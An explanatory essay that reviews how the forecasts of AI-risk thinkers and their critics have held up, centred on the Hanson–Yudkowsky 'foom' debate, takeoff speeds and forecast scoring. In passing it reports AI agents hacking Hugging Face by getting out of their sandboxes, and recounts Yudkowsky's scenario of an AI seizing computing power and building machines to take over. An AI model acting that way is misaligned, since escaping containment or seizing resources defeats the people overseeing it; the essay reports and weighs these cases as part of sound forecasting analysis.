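# How the Past Predictions of AI Risk Thinkers and Their Critics Have Held Up

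## Who made the predictions and how a prediction is scored

Since 2008, writers who believe advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and people who doubt them, have made public predictions about how AI would develop. A few of these predictions came with dates and probabilities. Most were part of long arguments about something else, so anyone checking them against events has to find them first.

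The idea behind the oldest of these disputes dates back to at least 1959, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, collected Good's guesses about the date. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years. Both dates passed without such a machine. The idea is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. This process might cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

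### The takeoff disputes, 2008 to 2021

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about very fast AI self-improvement, nicknamed "foom", in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to race ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected many people and firms to push AI forward together over decades. They debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's short history, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* contains the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

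Yudkowsky's argument for fast AI progress starts from who does the inventing. For a long time, human engineers thinking at human speed doubled the density of transistors on a chip about every year and a half. Yudkowsky imagined engineers who think a million times as fast, so that a year of thought takes them 31 seconds. If thinking were the only thing that mattered, they would produce the next generation of chips in about 47 seconds. But factories and experiments also take time. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells the argument and concedes that at such speeds other inputs would set the limit.

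Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to weeks, a slow one years or decades. The boundaries shift somewhat from writer to writer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider readership in 2014, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used three classes: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, decades or centuries for a slow one. Bostrom also proposed a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives as follows:

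rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If human engineers supply constant effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows linearly. If the system does the work itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence *I*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, where *R* is recalcitrance and *c* is a constant. With *R* constant, growth is exponential, and intelligence doubles every (*R* ln 2)/*c* years. If *R* falls as the system improves, each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is an explosion in the strict sense. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear again, so self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion. People who agree that AI will one day improve itself can still disagree completely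 about how fast, because they expect *R* to change in different ways.

By 2018 the best-known gradualist was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Gradualists expect AI to transform the world through continuous progress, with large effects well before superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version, which would already change the world. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year, while doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. Christiano's takeoff is "slow" only in comparison with the one Yudkowsky expected, and he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

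The difference affects how people should prepare. In a slow takeoff, people get warnings, can test weaker systems and have time to involve governments, although no single group controls the outcome. In a fast one, they must have their safety methods ready in advance, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system has great influence over the outcome. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2021 and later bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025.

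### Language models and the people who doubt them

The 2008 argument was about machines that nobody had built, while the later skeptics focused on large language models (LLMs).

An LLM is a neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters) that learns to predict text. Developers first cut an enormous body of writing into pieces, which are words or parts of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next piece more probable. After a vast number of these corrections, the model writes fluent text, though skeptics dispute how much it has learned about the world the text describes. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of instructions carried out well. They also let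 it attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and adjust it to make the successful attempts more likely, which is called reinforcement learning.

Scaling means improving models by using more computation (compute), data and parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor. Developers have since found other things to scale. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four drivers of progress: the initial training on text, reinforcement learning, extra computation while the model works on an answer, and software that lets the model act as an agent, using tools over many steps.

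Yann LeCun thinks scaling LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and was later chief AI scientist at Meta. In 2025 he said that scaling alone would not be enough, as Fortune (2025) reported. By April 2026 he was describing the approach as more or less a dead end, in remarks that Brown University (2026) published. He thinks a machine needs a world model, which is a system that predicts what the world will be like after a given action and can therefore plan. He has a commercial stake in being right, since his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build such systems.

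The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes LLMs as unreliable. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) writes that they are often spectacularly correct but at other times, unpredictably, "bafflingly wrong", and that this was as true in September 2026 as in 2022. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning have had one great success after another, but warns that current methods may reach a limit and that nobody knows when. He compares them to steam power, which transformed the world for about two hundred years but was no use for airplanes. This is more advice than forecast, but Brooks also published dated predictions on January 1, 2018. Both he and Marcus publicly score their own predictions.

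The linguist Emily Bender doubts the achievements themselves. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru discussed the AI news of summer 2026 in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argue that the mathematical results of those months were less novel than they looked, and that the hacking incidents were due to poor security.

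How capable AI will become and how dangerous it is are separate questions, so these people can't be placed on one scale from alarmed to calm. Marcus is the clearest case. In December 2025, at an event covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said that LLMs are not artificial general intelligence and called for a much stronger solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to do what people actually want. Nine months later he wanted a pause. He does not expect extinction, because he thinks humans are too resilient and too spread out, but he fears AI-made pathogens, wars started by AI-made disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure. His worry comes from his doubts about capability, because he thinks people are giving a lot of power to machines that are too unreliable to hold it.

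LeCun doubts LLMs at least as much but draws the opposite conclusion. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are deeply worried. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments that were supposed to contain them, and called such incidents entirely preventable. Gebru and Bender also blame bad security, but they accuse the companies of using talk of a "rogue model" to shift their own responsibility onto a product. Marcus concludes from such incidents that nobody should connect the technology to the internet yet. All four say they are unimpressed by the industry's claims, but they support at least three different policies between them.

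This limits what any score can show. If LLMs stalled next year, LeCun would have been right about them, but Marcus's fears about the systems already in use would be no more or less justified than they are now.

### Forecasts that state a probability

Predictions are simplest to score when the forecaster gives a probability. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Say Ana gives an 80% chance that a new bridge will open by June. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 has done worse than someone with no opinion who answers 50% each time.

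Ana cannot improve her prospects by exaggerating. If she really believes the chance is *q* and announces *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The logarithmic score has the same property. It is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, and its unit is the bit. Suppose Bo gave the bridge only 40%, and it opens. Ana scores 0.32 bits and Bo 1.32. The gap is exactly one bit, because Ana had given the true outcome twice the probability that Bo had. Over many questions people simply add up the bits. (Developers train language models with this same score, applied to the next piece of text.)

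The two scores differ most when a confident forecaster turns out to be wrong.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.32 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 6.64 |
| 0% | 1.00 | infinite |

When an event occurs, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance only slightly more than one who gave it 10%. The logarithmic score penalizes the 1% forecast twice as much, and it gives anyone who called the event impossible an infinite penalty that no later forecast can offset. The logarithmic score is therefore more informative for disputes about rare disasters, but it still barely separates the forecasters if the disaster doesn't happen. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026, in a post that Marcus reproduces, that he puts the chance of AI killing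 all humans within the next decade above 10%. If humanity survives the decade, someone who said exactly 10% would receive a penalty of 0.15 bits, and a skeptic who said 1% would receive 0.01. That difference of about a seventh of a bit is far too small to show who had the better judgment. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Evidence about who understands AI has to come mostly from the smaller predictions that the same people made along the way.

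### Predictions without numbers

Many of those smaller predictions have no probability attached. One way to assess them is to ask which of two views would have made the outcome more surprising.

Suppose two authors wrote essays before a railway opened. One thought that the townspeople were set in their ways and would stay at home. The other thought that people travel whenever travel is cheap. In the first year the trains ran full. A judge decided that somebody who believed the first essay would have given full trains perhaps a 10% chance, and somebody who believed the second, 60%. The ratio is six to one, or 2.6 bits in favor of the second author. This is the logarithmic score again, except that the judge supplied the probabilities.

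That is a large exception. A more charitable judge might read the first essay as allowing a 30% chance, which would shrink the advantage to two to one. Both judges also know what happened, which makes it hard to reconstruct honestly what an author would have expected. And the method only ranks the views it starts with, so one author can come out ahead even if both were badly wrong. If both would have expected full trains, full trains favor neither.

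### Four traps

Anyone who scores a public figure can get almost any result by choosing which predictions to count. Suppose Cara makes forty predictions, each no better than a coin toss, and about twenty come true. An admirer can reprint those, and a critic can reprint the rest, without misquoting her. Muehlhauser went back to the sources of famous failed AI forecasts and found that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it.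 The best protection is to settle on a document, or on everything a person predicted in some period, before looking at how the predictions turned out.

Loose wording also makes predictions hard to score. "Driverless buses will struggle in cities" can't be refuted, because a single breakdown would count as struggling. "No city will run a driverless bus line for paying passengers before 2030" is specific enough that people could tell if it failed. Takeoff predictions are often as vague as the first example. The research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying that a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, and by one account the takeoff Yudkowsky predicted could last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when it is considered to start. LeCun's 2025 statement that nobody would reach human-level AI *just* by scaling LLMs is similarly ambiguous. If an LLM with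 reinforcement learning, tools and a long time to think gets there, he can say that it took more than scaling, and his opponents can say that it was still an LLM.

A good score may also mean very little without a baseline, which is a simple rule to compare it with. In a town where it rains on one day in twenty, a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.10 sounds skilled, but forecasting a 5% chance of rain every day would earn a better score of 0.0475. Predictions that AI will *not* do some difficult thing by December have the same advantage, since most difficult things do not happen in any particular year. In a field that moves quickly, a more demanding baseline is that the recent trend will continue, and even that can be too low. In March 2025 Todd projected the trend forward to the end of 2026, and by October 2026 he judged his own numbers too slow. He found that superforecasters, people with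 outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated the pace most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He was scoring predictions about the speed of progress, so his result is not evidence either way about danger.

A conditional prediction cannot be scored until its condition is met. An engineer may predict that the valley will flood within an hour if the dam breaks, but while the dam holds, nobody can tell whether she is right. Much of the takeoff dispute has this form, because it concerns what happens once AI reaches roughly human ability. Christiano's claim about world output can fail only if output doubles in one year without first having doubled in four, and it has not yet doubled in either span. Sometimes, though, the reasoning behind a conditional prediction has consequences that people can check sooner. Christiano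 expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it, and people can check this before the world economy doubles.

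## What a rereading of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate shows

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky fills a book of some 700 pages, most of them about machines that still don't exist. But both men also said what they expected of ordinary AI research in the years before any takeoff, and people can now check those predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, collects such predictions from this book alone and compares how much the next fifteen years would have surprised each man's readers.

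### The two positions

In the debate book, Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant that a single AI would become far more intelligent than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades. It could do this without hands by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with delivery in 72 hours, and building molecular machines out of them. At the 2011 debate, he used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", to describe how the process would start. A small team would find a few deep insights, add them to what others had published, and build an AI that could reprogram itself.

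Yudkowsky compared such an AI to a pile of uranium. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of successors each neutron has. If *k* is 0.9994, a thousand neutrons dwindle to two or three after 10,000 generations, but if *k* is about a tenth of a percent higher, at 1.0006, they grow to about 400,000. He thought self-improvement would behave the same way. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s that could rewrite some of its own rules, improved a little and then stopped. He expected a better program's improvements to multiply, and thought only an implausibly exact law of diminishing returns would keep them at a pace that humans could follow.

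Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. He advised people to watch for a transition, lasting several years, to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times as fast. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how likely a single hand-coded AI, such as one built in a basement, was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance at less than 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. As he saw it, growth had jumped three times before, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and with each jump the people who started it had shared the gains more widely. He guessed that farming spread about half through farmers taking over land and half through their neighbors copying them.

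Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team showed working hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which is close to what Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to do. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools never redesigned the brains of the people using them.

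The uranium analogy did not persuade Hanson. He argued that anyone can build a model of explosive growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In real economies, he said, dozens of factors change together, including several such loops, and the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate. The audience at Jane Street went from favoring Yudkowsky 45–40 to favoring Hanson 33–32, mainly because twenty people no longer took a side.

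### Cyc and brain emulation

The reviewer found five predictions that seemed easy to judge and decided two in Yudkowsky's favor. One concerned Cyc, a project of Eurisko's inventor, Douglas Lenat. Since the 1980s, Lenat's staff had been entering common-sense facts into a database by hand, in a logical notation, so that a program could reason from them. Hanson admired the project and took from Lenat the view that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so people must type in knowledge until the AIs can learn by reading. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's content if Lenat was even roughly right.

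Yudkowsky called almost all of Cyc's content "fake knowledge". He proposed testing a system by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky was obviously right but noted that the company behind Cyc still had customers, who could audit how the program reached its conclusions. By 2011, Hanson had conceded that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

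Nothing since 2023 has strengthened the case for Cyc. The strongest models of December 2026 still get their knowledge by training on text. They also start in the condition Yudkowsky's test imposes, because developers convert each piece of text into an arbitrary number before training. Everything a model learns about the word "apple" comes from how that word's number occurs among the others.

The other prediction concerned whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Hanson thought this would probably come before AI that people program themselves. He estimated from trends that emulation would take two to six decades, and most older AI researchers thought their own goal was many decades off. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his idea as a bit weird now, though it seemed a bit weird in 2008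 too. The reviewer counted the prediction as only a small win for Yudkowsky because both men had said they were very uncertain about dates.

Nobody had emulated a human brain by December 2026, but Hanson's date has not failed, since two to six decades from 2008 means 2028 to 2068. The order he predicted, with emulation coming first, looks wrong, because AI would now have to stall for a long time at roughly its present level for that to happen.

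### What AIs can share

Whether growth stays local depends partly on whether AIs can trade what they learn, which Yudkowsky thought would be difficult. In 2008 nearly every ambitious AI project had its own overall design, and none bought ready-made knowledge from another. Even two copies of one program might have trouble, he wrote, because if both saw an apple for the first time and formed their own concepts of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Hanson replied that every new technology starts out in a confusing variety of forms and then settles on a standard. He expected AI to do the same once people were making products rather than research papers.

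Hanson was right about standards. Most leading AI systems now use one type of neural network, the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The reviewer also thought he was right about trading knowledge. Engineers routinely take what one network has learned about images or language and build it into another. They can also merge two related image generators by averaging their parameters and get a sensible result.

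Several commenters thought the reviewer had this one backwards. One of them observed that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and throw the old one away, as one would expect if Yudkowsky were right. If one language model has learned fact X and another has learned fact Y, there is no simple way to merge them. Averaging their weights generally works only when both models descend from the same partly trained network. Swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, doesn't change its behavior, so two networks that start from different random numbers can store the same knowledge in different places. Averaging them scrambles that knowledge, which is quite close to the problem with the apple.

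Other commenters answered that hobbyists were already moving knowledge between models in a different way, by training Meta's language model LLaMA on text written by OpenAI's stronger GPT-4 to improve it. This method, called distillation, has since become the subject of an international dispute. An unnamed US official told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026) that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

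So Yudkowsky was largely right that separately trained models have incompatible internals, but wrong about how much this would matter. He had allowed that two AIs could slowly build a common language from things they had both seen. Language models didn't have to, because they had all learned from human writing. Hanson was right about the consequence, but this is a much narrower win than the reviewer gave him.

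Hanson has a stronger claim on the fourth prediction, about whether an improvement to one AI would help others. Yudkowsky wrote that if AI projects kept their incompatible designs, an AI's improvements to itself would "definitely stay put, not spread". The designs converged, so his condition was never met, but he had clearly expected it to be. A better Transformer can help with speech, images and text. Since 2023, rival developers have also all adopted reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

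One commenter suspected that the reviewer had misunderstood the prediction. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that changes its own code, while the evidence is about human researchers reading each other's papers. An AI working inside a company might keep its discoveries there for commercial reasons, whatever its architecture. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2011, when he said that companies either publish their research or keep it to themselves, and don't trade it in closed networks.

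### Compute and algorithms

Yudkowsky did worst on the fifth prediction. He thought AI was held back by a lack of understanding, and that big computers were a poor substitute for it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky suspected that this was far more computing power than necessary. In a December 2008 comment, he guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could be built on a desktop computer from that year, or maybe even one from 1996. He argued that evolution had not designed the brain all that well, and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, while a processor takes billions of steps. He added that he had no real numbers behind the estimate.

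Yudkowsky gave hardware some role. He thought an AI that was improving itself too slowly might rent or seize ten thousand times as much computing power, which could set off an intelligence explosion. But he did not think people would need enormous computers to reach that point. As late as 2013 he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, though he couldn't rule out a large organization building it on huge amounts of hardware. Hanson wrote less about hardware, but in 2011 he remarked that most AI successes come when it gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously.

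This is a good description of what happened next. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet started the present AI boom by winning an image-recognition contest. The reviewer attributes its success mainly to graphics chips, which allowed its makers to train a much larger network than before, in about a week. From then until 2020, the compute used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months, for a total of about sixteen doublings, or a 65,000-fold increase. Someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have found this very surprising.

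Commenters made a reasonable case for the importance of algorithms. One thought that sending the 2017 Transformer paper back to 2008 would have done more good than sending a crate of modern chips, since people could have bought more hardware once they knew what to run on it. Another observed that by 2023 a laptop could run a respectable language model. Training a model takes vast amounts of compute, but running it takes far less, so perhaps a small computer can run a mind and the hard part is finding it. The reviewer replied that the laptop model was much weaker than the best models and could not continue learning, and that a 2023 laptop is more powerful than a 2008 desktop.

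Both trends have continued. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports on the future spending of five companies, most of it on data centers and their equipment. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Chips have not improved nearly that fast, so better algorithms and training must account for much of the drop. Yet companies have used the savings to build larger systems, and nobody has reached the frontier on a small budget.

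The claim about the desktop is hard to refute. If no one ever writes such a program, Yudkowsky can say that no one was clever enough, and he has more or less said so. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he attributed the heavy use of compute to researchers' cognitive limitations rather than to computer science. That may be true, but he was also forecasting how people would actually build AI, and that forecast was wrong.

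### Human knowledge and simple designs

The reviewer thought the remaining predictions were too ambiguous to credit to either man. The most important of them concerns what Hanson called content, the knowledge and habits that humanity has accumulated. At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that the design of the brain matters more than content, using chimpanzees as his example. Chimpanzees, he said, have brains much like ours and some skills we lack, such as fishing for ants with a stick, but they don't outdo us in any branch of science. Hanson replied that the rest of us would still outcompete a group of people who were given better brains and left in a forest, because we have everything our ancestors worked out.

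In 2017 the AI company DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without showing it any human games. Yudkowsky claimed this as strong evidence for his side. Hanson called it weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could make rapid progress. Language models later gave evidence for Hanson's side, because their developers train them on a large fraction of everything people have written. The reviewer leaned slightly toward Hanson, provided that language models turn out to matter more for general intelligence than game-playing programs do.

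As of December 2026 that condition seems to hold, but developers have partly merged the two approaches by using reinforcement learning, which lets a model trained on human writing improve through practice, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did. It is also unfair to say Yudkowsky believed human knowledge was unnecessary. At Jane Street he described an AI that would pull a great deal of information off the internet and absorb it very quickly. He denied that gathering this information would slow the AI down.

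A second ambiguous item is how many insights AI still needed. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, while Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements. The reviewer favored Hanson, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the main difference was more compute and the rest was engineering. Both descriptions can be true of the same model, so the answer depends on what counts as an insight.

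Yudkowsky has also claimed credit for expecting simple designs to be good at many things. In his discussion with Ngo, he recalled telling Hanson that humans design cars without a special "Car Design Cortex", and said that Hanson's view left no room for something like GPT-3. The reviewer searched the whole book for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky does say in the book that an AI with human-like ability in, for instance, biological research would need a whole mind that could learn other jobs too. Models that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations have borne out that prediction about breadth, but it does not cover whether the design would be simple.

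Hanson's predictions here held up less well than the reviewer suggested. One commenter argued that on Hanson's view deep learning, the training of large neural networks, should not have worked at all, because he thought intelligence required custom engineering for many separate skills. That was why he admired Cyc. The book supports this reading. In the same post in which he correctly predicted common standards, Hanson wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models have come much closer to that than he thought possible. In his defense, he added in the comments that AI would have to inherit big chunks of human content, and human writing is hardly raw data in the way camera pixels are. But he expected people to organize that content for the machine, and they mostly didn't need to.

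### How much of the score depends on the reader

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but allowed for anything from a tie to a clear win. Hanson led three to two on the five easier items, but his points for shared knowledge and shared improvements both come from a single correct guess that designs would converge. If they count as one point, the score is tied at two each. The result then depends on how much weight each item gets, and Hanson has the better case there because the growth of compute shaped the whole industry, whereas by 2008 few people besides Hanson and Lenat expected much from Cyc.

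Even within a single book, the reviewer had to choose which sentences to score, and admitted to skimming parts that seemed irrelevant. Counting the sentence about "pure fantasy" as a separate item puts Yudkowsky ahead. Some readers who reread the debate thought he came off better anyway. Others wanted to postpone judgment on most of the items, because Yudkowsky expects a lot to change before the intelligence explosion.

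In 2008, commenting on a list of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Hanson wrote that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each item and a rival forecast of the same things. He and Yudkowsky made rival forecasts in their debate but gave hardly any probabilities. A rereading can therefore identify large errors, such as Hanson's on Cyc and Yudkowsky's on compute, where no plausible guess at the missing probabilities would change who did better. It can't reliably show who forecast better when the two differ by only one item.

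The reviewer also drew a lesson about method. Hanson had argued that people should forecast with ideas that have already worked elsewhere, such as those of growth economics, and should distrust theories invented for the question at hand. His predictions about standards and sharing came from ordinary economics and held up well. His prediction about emulation also came from respectable sources, namely trend lines and the opinions of experienced AI researchers, but it held up badly.

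### The explosion itself

None of this shows whether an AI that can improve itself will far outpace everyone else. Yudkowsky's prediction depends on a fairly specific condition. He expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook, though he thought a cascade might begin earlier. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, but people still direct and do much of the work.

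Yudkowsky also listed things that should not happen if he was right. Programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability by their own efforts, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. If they then pushed it past the level of a very clever human and it still improved only smoothly, he would simply be wrong. Language models have followed the first part of this path. It is hard to say how far they are along the second, because they surpass most people at mathematics and programming but still fail at things most people find easy. The longer they keep improving at a pace people can follow, the stronger the evidence against his theory.

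AI development needs so much compute that a takeoff in a basement is implausible, at least for now. A company with an enormous data center could still pull away from its competitors, so Yudkowsky could yet be right that takeoff would be local. The speed of takeoff is a separate question. If several companies took off together within a month, Yudkowsky would have been right about the speed, and Hanson would have been right that progress would be shared.

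Yudkowsky declined to make numerical predictions about the course of the intelligence explosion because he thought small irregularities would grow too quickly for anyone to calculate. A reader of his post *Hard Takeoff* objected that he then couldn't say the explosion might take an hour or a day but not six months. Another reader pointed out that if the explosion doesn't start until an AI can rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning.

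The only probabilities in the dispute are Hanson's 1% and the 10% that he attributed to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's forecast would score at least 3.3 bits better than Hanson's if one AI did suddenly take over, while Hanson's would score only a small fraction of a bit better if that never happened. Neither man set a deadline, so there is no date on which the question could be settled in Hanson's favor.

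## Expected routes to superintelligence and the route deep learning took

Yudkowsky had once intended to build the kind of AI he described at Jane Street, one created in a basement. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its original purpose was to create a superintelligence as soon as possible, though it now warns about AI.

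### Seed AI and Flare

A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can surpass people through recursive self-improvement. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed finishing one by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He meant these dates as a deadline, not as the most likely dates, because he feared that nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) would soon allow someone to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence to exist first.

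He originally thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software, and an industry would grow up around it by selling AI that helped programmers. By April 2001 he had decided that better theory might let one private team build the mind in three stages. In both plans, people would design the mind in detail. He rejected the idea that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", or of simple principles and a lot of knowledge. Developers later built language models in roughly the way he had rejected.

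The institute also launched a project in July 2001 to create its own programming language, Flare (KurzweilAI, *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched*, 2001). The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) explains how the language was meant to help an AI edit itself. Flare would store a program as a tree of named parts, and each part could carry notes, such as a set of tests or a rule that a function must not change anything outside itself. An AI could then alter the function, run it, catch any broken rules and measure the result against the tests. The designers expected to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language", though they thought at least nine-tenths of the work on a self-improving AI had little to do with programming languages.

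Yudkowsky expected most of the work of building a general AI to be cognitive theory. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The developers of today's models don't design concepts or thoughts, and any concepts a model has form during training.

One part of the plan has held up. Yudkowsky called source code the natural domain of AI and expected cheaper software development to pay for the early stages. Programming has since become one of the main jobs businesses buy AI for.

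### Bostrom's paths

Bostrom committed to much less. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of part of his book, lists five possible routes: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improvements to human biology, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence and better biology might produce only a weak form of it. He thought smarter or better organized people would mostly just develop AI or emulation sooner.

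In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom also ranked the routes by preference, though he wrote that nobody knew which would reach superintelligence first. He most favored making humans more competent before they built superintelligent machines. Among ways to build an AI directly, he preferred a mathematical approach, because the builders would then probably understand their system and might prove theorems about how it would behave. He disliked "neuromorphic" AI, which copies a few principles from the brain, and brute force, which uses enormous computing power to search for a design that works. Either could succeed even if its builders did not fully understand what they had made.

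Deep learning combines the two routes Bostrom disliked, since a neural network is loosely modeled on the brain and training is a very large search. He had therefore described the successful route in outline and explained why it was worrying. But he didn't say how likely it was to come first, so this can't be scored as a forecast.

His main example of brute force was replaying evolution on a computer. He estimated that this would take 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is one calculation per second for a year. He concluded that it would be out of reach for a century unless someone found a more efficient way. A member of the reading group calculated that $500 billion would buy about 10²⁰ FLOPS-years, which is 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ times too little.

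The same reader then explained how the gap might shrink. Evolution changes genes at random and gets back little information beyond how well the animal did. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, computes a correction for every parameter. The gain in efficiency can be as large as the number of parameters, so a network with ten billion parameters might learn up to ten billion times as efficiently. Developers never had to replay evolution, and training on human writing gave them a further shortcut.

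### Garfinkel's list of misses

In 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, reviewed Yudkowsky's older forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and argued that people should not trust his estimates more than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called extremely high.

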